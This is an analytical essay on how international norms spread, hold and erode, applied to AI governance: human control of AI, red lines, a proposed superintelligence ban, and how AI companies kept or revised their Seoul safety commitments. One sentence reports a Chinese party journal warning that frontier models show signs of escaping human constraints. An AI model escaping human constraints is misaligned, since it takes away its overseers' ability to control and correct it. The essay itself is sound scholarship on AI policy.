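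Many norms never get this far. Some people who campaigned for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, which did not spread as suffrage did. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several explanations for such differences. Norms seem to spread more easily if they are clear, resemble norms that people already accept, and have the support of countries that others admire. It also helps if they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the cause of that harm is obvious. Campaigners against landmines, for example, could show photographs of injured children.

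The model has well-known gaps. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that it treats norm entrepreneurs as outsiders who lobby governments, although governments and presidents can play this role themselves, as Finland and Norway did with the Call for Control. The model also pays little attention to domestic politics after the early stage, and treats a norm's meaning as settled once states have adopted it. It leaves out organised opponents, whom Alan Bloomfield calls "antipreneurs". His example is Russia, which has resisted every precedent that might strengthen the doctrine that states have a responsibility to protect people from atrocities.

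### Where the tipping point lies

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. By 1930, twenty states had accepted women's suffrage, roughly a third of those that existed. In May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on landmines, again around a third, and more than 120 signed the mine ban convention that December.

They call this a tentative hypothesis, and it should be treated as one, because both examples are norms that succeeded and scholars identified the tipping points afterwards. Testing whether one-third is a special threshold would also require counting the norms that reached it and then stalled.

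Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France produced landmines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than support from a country that had never owned any. But the cascade didn't need every important state, and it went ahead after the United States refused to join.

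A day after its launch, 21 countries supported the Call for Control, about 11% of the UN's 193 members. A third would be 65 states. But even 65 would be a poor sign of progress if they didn't include the United States or China, because a ban on superintelligence, unlike a ban on landmines, might not protect people if some states stay out.

The best-known experiment on tipping points gives a lower figure. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked each to name it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name.

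The researchers then added people instructed to use the same new name every time, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25%, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where the minority made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person was enough to change the outcome.

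A quarter of the group can be enough because people judge from a limited number of encounters. Suppose each participant remembers the last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 25% of the group insists on the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, there is about a 1.4% chance that most of a participant's last 12 partners used the new name. If only 15% insist on it, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes the next switch more likely. Because the committed minority never switches back, this process sustains itself once the minority is above a certain size.

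The result transfers only loosely to states. The participants were playing a coordination game, in which nobody cared which name won and switching had no downside once enough partners had switched. A government that stops developing powerful AI gives up something it wants, and may be in a prisoner's dilemma. The participants also had equal influence and met at random, whereas a few governments have far more influence than the rest and choose whom they deal with. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. Their model suggested that a bias towards the old convention would raise the threshold only slightly, but a government's fear of losing a war is much stronger than such a bias.

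The experiment is more relevant to AI problems that involve coordination, such as choosing a common format for reporting accidents. Committed users of one format might lead the rest to adopt it, even if they were well short of a majority.

Norms can also lag behind what people think. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a norm still reflects people's attitudes. If most AI researchers privately wanted a slowdown but each believed the others didn't, their behaviour would look the same as if they wanted to race.

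### Why anyone obeys

Suppose an AI company waits for outside testers to examine each model before releasing it. Observers could count this as compliance and still not know whether the company would wait next year, which depends on why it waits.

Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of a penalty, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Hurd means legitimacy in the eyes of the person obeying, whether or not the rule is just. Thomas (2013) separates this social legitimacy from legal and moral legitimacy, and from habit, which can keep people following a rule after they have stopped thinking about it.

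Rules that depend on fear need constant surveillance because people break them when nobody is looking. Rules that depend on self-interest are easier to maintain, but participants keep reassessing their interests and leave when a better option appears. Legitimacy takes longer to build but then needs less enforcement, because people who accept a rule need a special reason to break it. Most rules rest on a mixture of fear, self-interest and legitimacy, and the mixture can change, as it did for many governments that first ruled by coercion and that citizens now regard as legitimate.

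Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, asked in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) what makes a rule seem legitimate to states when no world government can enforce it. He gave four answers:

- The rule is clear enough for states to know what it requires. "Do not train a model above this limit without outside tests" does better here than "develop AI responsibly".
- It has a recognised origin, such as a respected institution or a long-standing procedure.
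- It is coherent, meaning that it treats like cases alike. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has trouble with this because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons.
- It is connected to wider rules about how states make law, such as the principle that they must keep their agreements.

By these standards, the MIRI draft treaty would do well on clarity, because it sets numerical limits on training, but less well on origin, because two governments would control its rules. Franck's list describes features of a rule, while Hurd defines legitimacy as a belief, so a government might still see no reason to obey a clear, coherent rule with a perfect legal pedigree.

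In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri puts more weight on what people expect of one another. She argues that people follow a social norm on the condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should follow it too. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is not a social norm, because people would do it whatever anyone else did or thought. Refusing to torture someone is a moral conviction rather than a social norm for a person who would refuse even if everyone else approved.

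The two expectations can conflict. In an experiment published in 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people divide money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done, or what those participants thought was right. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed what others had done. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI through declarations. A company may learn from a declaration that others think it should slow down, but it can also see whether they are slowing down themselves.

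The different motives predict different behaviour if circumstances change:

| Why a company waits for outside tests | If nobody is checking | If most rivals stop waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fears a penalty | It stops waiting | It waits as long as the penalty remains |
| Waiting is profitable | It waits as long as that is true | It recalculates |
| It follows a social norm | It waits if it thinks others do | It probably stops too |
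| It believes that waiting is right | It waits | It waits, perhaps at a loss |

Outsiders can rarely run such a test, so they must rely on other signs. Hurd considers five: how often people comply, what reasons they give for complying, what excuses they give for breaking the rule, whether others defend it, and whether fear and self-interest are enough to explain what happened. None is conclusive. A high rate of compliance is consistent with any motive, and politicians may claim they acted on principle when they acted out of convenience, or the reverse.

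A government that has internalised a rule may see no conflict between the rule and its interests, because the rule has already changed what it considers its interests to be. Looking only for cases in which a state obeys against its own interests would miss this influence.

Excuses are perhaps the most useful sign that a norm has authority. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it had thought nobody objected to them. An excuse shows that the speaker expects the audience to accept the norm, whether or not the speaker does.

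### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. Her evidence comes mainly from records of what American leaders said when they could have used the weapons.

In 1945, American leaders mostly treated the atomic bomb as another weapon for winning the war. By the Korean War, they had begun to feel constrained in using it. When President Truman said in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb, he caused such alarm abroad that the British prime minister flew to Washington. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Although they plainly hadn't internalised the taboo themselves, they had noticed that other people had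 begun to do so.

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using its nuclear weapons. Before the Gulf War in 1991, Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked for a study of nuclear options against the Iraqi army. General Colin Powell had it prepared, showed it to Cheney and then had it destroyed. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear weapons before the fighting began.

Tannenwald argues that a norm grew stronger over these decades. Peace movements and states without nuclear weapons promoted it. American leaders at first saw it as a political obstacle, but later leaders increasingly shared it. This resembles the three stages, except that the most powerful state was among the last to accept the norm.

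Deterrence is the obvious rival explanation, since a state that uses a nuclear weapon may be attacked with one in return. This convincingly explains why the United States and the Soviet Union held back in their later confrontations. It explains less well why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, when the Soviet Union had few bombs and little ability to deliver them to America, or against Iraq, which had no bombs. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, which suggests that Argentina's leaders didn't expect Britain to use them.

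But even if fear of retaliation didn't stop American leaders from using nuclear weapons, something other than a taboo might have. Scientists advising the Pentagon during the Vietnam War concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring little military benefit and might encourage others to use them against American forces. Powell wrote that his study had left him in no doubt that nuclear weapons were impractical on the battlefield, which is a military objection more than a moral one. Leaders might also have worried about losing allies or setting a precedent. These reasons could have kept the weapons unused for decades even if no one considered their use unthinkable.

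#### What the public says

If the taboo against using nuclear weapons were widely shared, ordinary people would be reluctant to use them even when they would work better than the alternatives. Press, Sagan and Valentino tested this on 750 Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, that the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear weapons, and that either option would kill about the same number of civilians.

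About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it and the conventional strike both had a 90% chance of success, and just over half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because it might set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies, which is self-interest in Hurd's terms.

Sagan and Valentino went further in an experiment they published in 2017. They described a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% of the Americans they surveyed preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it if it would kill two million. In both versions, about 59% said they would approve if the president chose to use it.

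Such attitudes extend beyond Americans judging their own government. Schwartz (2024) recounts that in 1950, officials in Washington expected the American public to rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but expected more people in allied countries to doubt that it was just. But Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which support for a nuclear strike was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out. It ranged from 37% to 54%. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear retaliation than they would in a war with Russia or China.

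These figures are hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense, at least among the public, but they don't show complete indifference either. When the two weapons worked equally well and killed the same number of people, about four in five respondents avoided the nuclear one, whereas indifferent respondents would have split about evenly. Respondents generally found nuclear weapons less acceptable, but for many of them a military advantage outweighed this.

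Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios in this research are fictitious and lack the political stakes and context of a real decision. Tannenwald similarly argues that a taboo works through officials, institutions, allies and public debate, which survey respondents don't encounter. In a real crisis, respondents would hear generals, churches and foreign governments arguing about the decision, and might change their minds. She still treats the results as a warning that the public might not restrain a president who wanted to use the weapons.

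Her reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. If the taboo depends on officials and institutions, its strength depends on who holds office. Public debate in a crisis could also increase support for nuclear use, particularly if thousands of soldiers had just died. In a series of experiments based on the Iran scenario, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found no general human attitude to using nuclear weapons. Much depended on context, on how people think about risk, and on the individual.

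Newer weapons may help distinguish between the explanations. A small, accurate nuclear weapon could destroy a bunker while killing few civilians. If people object to nuclear weapons mainly because they kill so many people, such a weapon should seem more acceptable. If they object to anything nuclear, or mainly fear retaliation, the lower death toll should make much less difference.

Historical records and surveys together indicate that American leaders have felt normative pressure against using nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown that this pressure would have been enough without military caution and fear of the consequences. A norm for AI might likewise have to work alongside other reasons for restraint.

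### Candidate norms for AI

Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, which gave the nuclear taboo an advantage that most proposed AI norms lack. The taboo also applied only to using nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them while it was growing stronger. A norm against building superintelligence would have to stop states before they had the technology they wanted.

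#### Human control

The idea that people should stay in control of AI has the widest support. The governments behind the Call for Control endorsed it in 2026, and China and the United States have both spoken in favour of it. It also fits easily with existing law. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that the law generally treats an algorithm's mistake as that of the person or company using it. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but critics worried that companies would use this status to avoid liability.

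Broad support is easier to get while a norm is vague. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, distinguishes the principle a government appeals to from the action it says the principle requires. In the 2000s, President George W. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture, without saying which treatment of prisoners he would count as torture. A government could similarly affirm human control over AI while its officers approved a system's recommendations too quickly to examine them.

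Stimmer considers a norm stronger when expectations about it are clearer, when more of the important actors share them, and when it covers more situations. Human control has broad support, but expectations about it are unclear. If endorsements were enough, its cascade would have begun, but it is still emerging if judged by agreement on what anyone must do.

Better evidence would come from a case in which following the norm put a state at a disadvantage. Suppose a navy believed that a fully automated missile defence would react two seconds faster, but kept an officer in charge of firing because it thought a machine should not make that decision. If the navy kept the officer even while believing that its rivals had automated their defences, the norm would have passed Bicchieri's test and become something closer to a conviction. Automating as soon as it suspected its rivals had done so would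 show that its commitment had depended on theirs.

#### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI. More than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but deliberately endorses none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

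Norm entrepreneurs first need supporters, and a general call is easier to sign than a specific one, but it leaves little for anyone to comply with. The campaign's examples are at quite different stages, so it makes more sense to judge them one at a time.

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is the furthest along of the bans meant to prevent catastrophe, because the United States and China have already agreed to the principle. The principle is clear, it builds on an existing fear of nuclear war, and neither government gives up much by accepting it. Because they give up so little, their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a red line that required a significant concession.

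The number of states that endorse a norm can reveal little about whether they follow it. The campaign points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have adopted a prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, three times as many as Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold requires. Yet The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a declaration by former leaders and AI experts, says that AI systems are enabling mass surveillance. States seem to have formally accepted this norm without the change in behaviour that a cascade should bring.

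A red line against AI systems that produce sexual images of children may have better prospects because it protects an obviously vulnerable group from a harm that people readily understand. An AI system that improves itself beyond human control is harder to picture, and there are no victims to show before the harm occurs.

The Elders' declaration is broader, calling for urgent action on military AI, human rights and the environment, and for a definition of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects. This might attract governments that worry more about water shortages than about superintelligence, but the declaration specifies no red lines. At least seven of its 16 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had also signed the earlier red lines call, so the two declarations are weaker evidence of a spreading norm than declarations from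 two unconnected groups would be.

The signatures from inside the industry and from both leading countries are more promising. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, several prominent Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. If norms take hold through professions, these signatories would have to teach them to new engineers. But they can sign a request to governments and still keep racing until governments act. A person in an assurance game, who prefers to stop only if others do too, might sincerely do both.

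#### A ban on superintelligence

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories came from across American politics. In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, lists Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the supporters. Miotti also says that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits, up to and including a ban.

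This is norm emergence, and it has succeeded in some ways. In under a year, campaigners have named the problem, built organisations and won over some politicians. But neither critical state has adopted the norm, and lawmakers who want binding limits don't necessarily want a ban.

It is even more telling that those pursuing superintelligence make no excuses for it. Sam Altman has described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else, and the White House Accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title. A chemical company would not advertise battlefield nerve gas this way. Altman has also called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet he evidently doesn't expect customers, investors or the American government to shun him for pursuing it.

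Miotti cites nuclear weapons as evidence that international restraint is possible, since nobody has used one in war since 1945. They are a less encouraging precedent for a ban on development, because ten states have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. A better precedent would be the many countries that could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. Several of them had American protection, though, and no ally can offer a comparable guarantee to the United States or China.

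The most interesting sign from a critical state came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

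The essay suggests that Chinese officials can now take the danger seriously in public, which would make it easier for advocates there to argue for limits. The essay could also serve a government that wanted to slow an American lead or look responsible. Following Hurd, one could tell these motives apart by watching what the party does when the warning conflicts with something else it wants. If Beijing ordered a leading Chinese laboratory to stop a promising line of research, and told other countries that the work was too dangerous, it would be acting as a norm leader. An American company that dropped superintelligence from its stated aims, or felt it had to explain why it was still pursuing it, would be a smaller sign of the same change.

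## How norms lose authority

A norm can lose authority even after nearly every government has accepted it. For decades the United States worked to make the international ban on torture more precise and easier to enforce. In 2002 its government lawyers began arguing that the ban did not rule out waterboarding. Some scholars thought the norm was dying, while others thought arguing about a norm can strengthen it. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what makes a norm strong.

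### Measuring the strength of a norm

Norm robustness means how widely actors accept a norm and how far it guides their behaviour, even under challenge. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, list four measures of it that Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, two German political scientists, proposed in 2019:

- whether actors accept the norm in treaties and public statements;
- whether they comply with it;
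- how others react to violations, for example with criticism or sanctions;
- whether institutions have built it into their laws and procedures.

Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, would also count the beliefs, statements and actions of non-state actors. This matters for AI because companies carry out most of the activities a norm would restrain.

Measures of whether a norm is accepted and whether it is followed can give different results. All of UNESCO's members have accepted a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, yet such surveillance continues. A norm can also lose acceptance while behaviour hardly changes.

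A single violation shows little about whether a norm is losing authority until we know what happens next. Suppose ten companies have promised to publish safety tests with every new model, and one releases a model without them, which puts compliance at 90%. If the other nine object and the company publishes its tests a month later, everyone has learned that the promise counts. If nobody comments and two more companies skip their tests the next time, the promise is losing authority.

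Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that a norm stays stable as long as compliance is fairly high and people still describe breaches as violations. A government that hides or denies a violation evidently expects disapproval, and others restate the norm when they condemn the violation. Hidden violations are the hardest to interpret because nobody can react to what they don't know about, and several governments may be secretly breaking the same rule.

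### Disputes over application and over validity

Early researchers mostly assumed that any challenge weakened a norm. Their critics replied that argument could give a norm legitimacy, but they didn't say how much argument was too much. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the effect depends on what the argument is about.

In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, one side denies that the norm should govern such cases. A company that says its new model is too weak to need a safety report is disputing application. If it says companies shouldn't have to publish safety reports, it is disputing validity.

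The drafters of a rule cannot foresee every case, so disputes over how it applies are unavoidable, and settling them can make the rule clearer. These disputes are most common when a rule is abstract and requires states to act rather than refrain from acting.

The responsibility to protect is a rule of this kind. In 2005 United Nations members agreed that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that if a state fails to do so, other states should act through the Security Council. In 2008 Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, whose military rulers refused foreign help. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the norm, but other governments disagreed. After the dispute it was clear that the norm does not cover natural disasters unless a government is responsible for mass harm to its people.

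Governments also argued about Libya in 2011, where it was hard to separate protecting civilians from overthrowing the regime, and about Syria, where the Security Council could not agree to act. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count these as disputes over application too, because hardly anyone denied that states have a duty to protect their people. That seems right about what governments said, but the norm does little to help people under attack if governments accept it and then dispute its application every time.

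Whaling shows how a dispute can change from one kind to the other. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, which had stopped by the end of the decade, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. The early disputes were about exemptions, such as which indigenous communities could hunt and whether Japan's "scientific" whaling was really science. Japan worked hard to argue that its hunts were legal.

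During the 1990s whaling states began to attack the ban on commercial whaling. Its supporters had presented it as a temporary measure until scientists knew more about whale numbers. Scientists later found that some populations, including minke whales, were not endangered, but the supporters kept the ban. Norway, Iceland and Japan defended whaling as sustainable use of a natural resource, and several Caribbean and African governments objected to Western countries deciding what others may eat. In 2006 the International Whaling Commission passed a resolution in favour of whaling, but changing the ban required a three-quarters majority.

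Behaviour changed much less than opinion. Norway and Iceland killed 516 minke whales commercially in 2012, and Japan took 424 whales under scientific permits, while people in those countries were eating less whale meat. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but ended its Antarctic hunts.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the shift partly on sanctions threats and attacks on whaling ships, which turned an industry of little economic value into a matter of national principle. They also blame the Commission's lack of a neutral body to settle disputes over its rules. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme in 2014, but by then the two sides had been entrenched for years.

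### The torture ban after 2001

The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in war or an emergency. Between 2002 and 2008 the CIA held 119 people in secret prisons and at Guantánamo Bay. It subjected 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation, which included waterboarding, sleep deprivation, stress positions and mock burials. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) traces how the American government defended this treatment and what happened to the norm against torture.

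President Bush never claimed a right to torture. Lawyers at the Justice Department instead wrote secret memos that narrowed the ban in four ways:

- The president's powers as commander-in-chief put him beyond the reach of international law.
- "Enemy combatants" were a new category of people whom the laws of war did not protect.
- Human rights law did not apply in places that the United States merely controlled, such as Guantánamo Bay.
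- Treatment counted as torture only if the suffering was extreme, on the level of organ failure or death.

The ban is supposed to protect everyone, everywhere, at all times, so an exemption for certain prisoners in certain places contradicts its central claim. Lesch and colleagues therefore conclude that the memos' apparent arguments about application were a disguised attack on the norm's validity.

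This is a weak point in the theory. If a government can disguise one kind of dispute as the other, researchers have to judge which kind it is, and knowing the outcome may bias them. A fairer test might be how much of the rule would remain if everyone accepted the argument. By that test, the memos were an attack on the ban, since any government could call its prisoners enemy combatants.

The American challenge grew from 2002 to 2006. In 2006 John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, led a large delegation to Geneva to present an overdue report to the Committee against Torture, the independent experts who monitor the convention. The delegation defended the narrow definition of torture and argued that the laws of war, not the convention, governed armed conflicts.

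The committee's experts rejected both arguments and told the United States to give up waterboarding and similar methods wherever it held prisoners. They said that whether treatment counts as torture depends on its purpose, such as extracting a confession, as well as on how much it hurts. They later confirmed in a general statement that fighting terrorism justifies no exception. American officials replied that the committee had no power to issue binding interpretations, but they kept taking part in its reviews. The American challenge had virtually disappeared by 2008, and President Obama withdrew the memos after taking office.

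The committee's share of the credit is uncertain. Congress had banned cruel treatment of prisoners at the end of 2005, and in June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that basic protections of the Geneva Conventions covered al-Qaeda detainees. American security officials also worried about their country's reputation and increasingly doubted that the methods worked. Lesch and colleagues accept that other factors contributed, and argue only that the committee's response helped to consolidate the opposition and keep the American position from spreading.

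Very few governments copied the American arguments, and allies criticised the programme in public and in private, although several had helped with it earlier. On the four measures, stated acceptance stayed high, even in Washington, and the ban remained part of national and international law, but compliance failed badly and other governments reacted late. In 2017 President Trump said he believed that torture worked, a much more open challenge than the memos, but he deferred to his defence secretary, who disagreed, and the programme did not return.

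Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, classifies the dispute as one that clarified the norm, because states came to agree on both the principle and what it required. Before the Iraq war, by contrast, governments agreed on the principle behind weapons inspections but not on what to do. They agreed to a no-fly zone over Libya but not on its justification, and they agreed on neither the principle nor the action in the dispute over Kosovo's status.

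*Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) uses the case to assess a view of internalisation in which norms remain open to dispute. Unlike Finnemore and Sikkink's model, this view does not assume that states comply almost automatically with norms they have internalised. If this view is right, even a well-established norm against dangerous AI development would need people ready to defend it.

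### What six disputes have in common

The fullest comparison is *International Norm Disputes*, a book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023). It covers four recent disputes, over torture, the responsibility to protect, whaling and the duty to prosecute international crimes, and two historical ones, over the transatlantic slave trade and privateering (the licensing of private ships by governments to attack enemy trade). For the recent cases, the researchers examined debates in international organisations, newspapers and diplomatic records, and classified each challenge by whether it disputed the norm's application or its validity.

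They found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, but tend to remain robust when challengers dispute only how to apply them, unless the dispute becomes permanent. That exception matters for the responsibility to protect, because if governments never settle what a norm requires, nobody can say whether a state has violated it.

The duty to prosecute contrasts with the norm against torture. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court obliges states to prosecute the worst crimes, and the Court steps in if they can't or won't. African governments helped found the Court and referred its first cases. In 2008 the Court's prosecutor sought an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case for the sake of peace efforts in Darfur, as the treaty permits. The Council took note of the request but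 did not act on it, and a proposal to let the General Assembly decide such matters also failed.

These complaints were mostly about how the rules were applied. When they brought no change, the African Union told its members in 2009 not to help arrest al-Bashir, who made more than 75 trips abroad after his indictment. Some governments began to call the Court a colonial instrument, and the African Union eventually urged its members to leave it, though few tried.

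Legal status does not explain why the torture ban fared better, since both norms are precise, legally binding and applied by outside bodies. The challengers' power does not explain it either, since a superpower failed to loosen the torture ban while much weaker states weakened the Court's authority. Zimmermann and colleagues found that relative power mattered in the two historical disputes, but that in the recent ones the shift towards attacking the norms' validity arose because institutions were seen as unfair. The Committee against Torture reviews every member by the same procedure, whereas the Court's cases can depend on the Security Council, where three of the five permanent members have not joined the Court.

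Another possible explanation is self-interest, since the Court was threatening presidents with prison while the committee could only criticise them. Lesch and colleagues reply that self-interest explains the conduct of Sudan and Kenya, whose leaders were under investigation, but not the wider African support for them. They also describe their comparison as an illustration that needs further testing, which is fair for a theory built on so few cases.

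If a norm's authority depends on its fairness, an AI treaty could lose authority however strictly it bound its members. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a country outside the Executive Council could object to an inspection or a training limit but would have no vote on it. If the Council rejected several of its objections, that country's government might stop asking for different limits and start saying that the United States and China had no right to set them.

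*Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (Lantis and Wunderlich, 2018) compares the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to a larger set of rules against nuclear proliferation, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which belongs to no such set. The results suggest that surrounding rules and institutions also help norms withstand challenges.

Scholars have not settled on one explanation for why norms lose authority. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, report that scholars measure the robustness of norms so differently that they often reach competing conclusions. The explanations scholars offer include coercion, stigma, disputes, precedents set by violations, and the strength of laws and institutions. Lesch and Zimmermann want researchers to combine these explanations and work out when a norm reaches a turning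 point. For now, nobody can reliably predict whether a norm under pressure will recover.

### How norms disappear

Some norms do not recover. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that a norm begins to erode when states break it and nobody punishes them, which encourages others to do the same. The norm has disappeared once people no longer describe the new practice as a violation. They compared six security cases and found that the outcome depended on how strong the challengers were relative to the defenders, how deeply the norm was embedded in institutions, and how precise it was.

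The norm against mercenaries faded slowly. African states and the UN campaigned against them in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments later hired private military companies on a large scale, notably in Iraq and Afghanistan, and called their employees contractors. These governments rarely had to argue that mercenaries were acceptable, because the definition of a mercenary was loose enough for the new companies to fall outside it.

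The limits on submarine warfare lost authority much faster. Under a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship before making sure the people on board were safe. The United States had supported this rule, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to sink, and Germany was already ignoring the rule.

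A norm seems most likely to fade slowly when circumstances are fairly stable and it is vague enough for practice to drift away from it unnoticed. A norm is more likely to be replaced quickly when it is precise, a sudden change such as a war makes it very burdensome to follow, and an alternative practice is already available.

AI norms could fade gradually or collapse suddenly. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on autonomous weapons, which found that armies can establish what counts as appropriate by developing, testing and using such systems, without any public debate. If the time officers had to approve each target fell from a minute to five seconds over a few years, human control could fade while every government still endorsed it. A limit on training runs is more precise, so it would be more likely to collapse suddenly, perhaps after one government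 announced that a rival was about to win the AI race.

### The promises made in Seoul

These tests can now be applied to the promises AI companies have made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised, with no exception for competition, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

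In March 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies that had published such policies. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were not among them. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

The frameworks were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Most companies did not say at what level of capability they would pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. But without a stated level, it is hard to see how anyone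 could tell whether a company had kept its most important promise, which was to pause when the risks became too great.

The norm that AI developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them has gained institutional support since the AI Seoul Summit. California now requires this of large developers, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for something similar.

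#### What the companies disputed

Several companies have since departed from their promises or rewritten them. Their reasons matter because they indicate whether the companies still accept the norm.

| Change | Reason given | What the company disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google removes its ban on AI for weapons (February 2025) | Democracies should lead in AI and use it for national security | Mainly the norm itself |
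| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report (March 2025) | The release was experimental | Application |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report (April 2025) | It was not a frontier model | Application |
| OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards (April 2025) | A rival might release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Cost of acting alone |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report (July 2025) | None at the time | Nothing openly |
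| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause training (February 2026) | Pausing alone would not help if rivals carried on | Cost of acting alone |

The disputes over safety reports are the least worrying kind. OpenAI and Google didn't deny that frontier models need reports, and Google published one for Gemini a few weeks later. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, it replied that it was keeping them. But nobody has the authority to decide what counts as a frontier model, or whether a product the public can already use is still experimental. A company that can settle every doubtful case in its own favour may end up publishing very little. The whaling ban also gave nobody the authority to settle doubtful cases.

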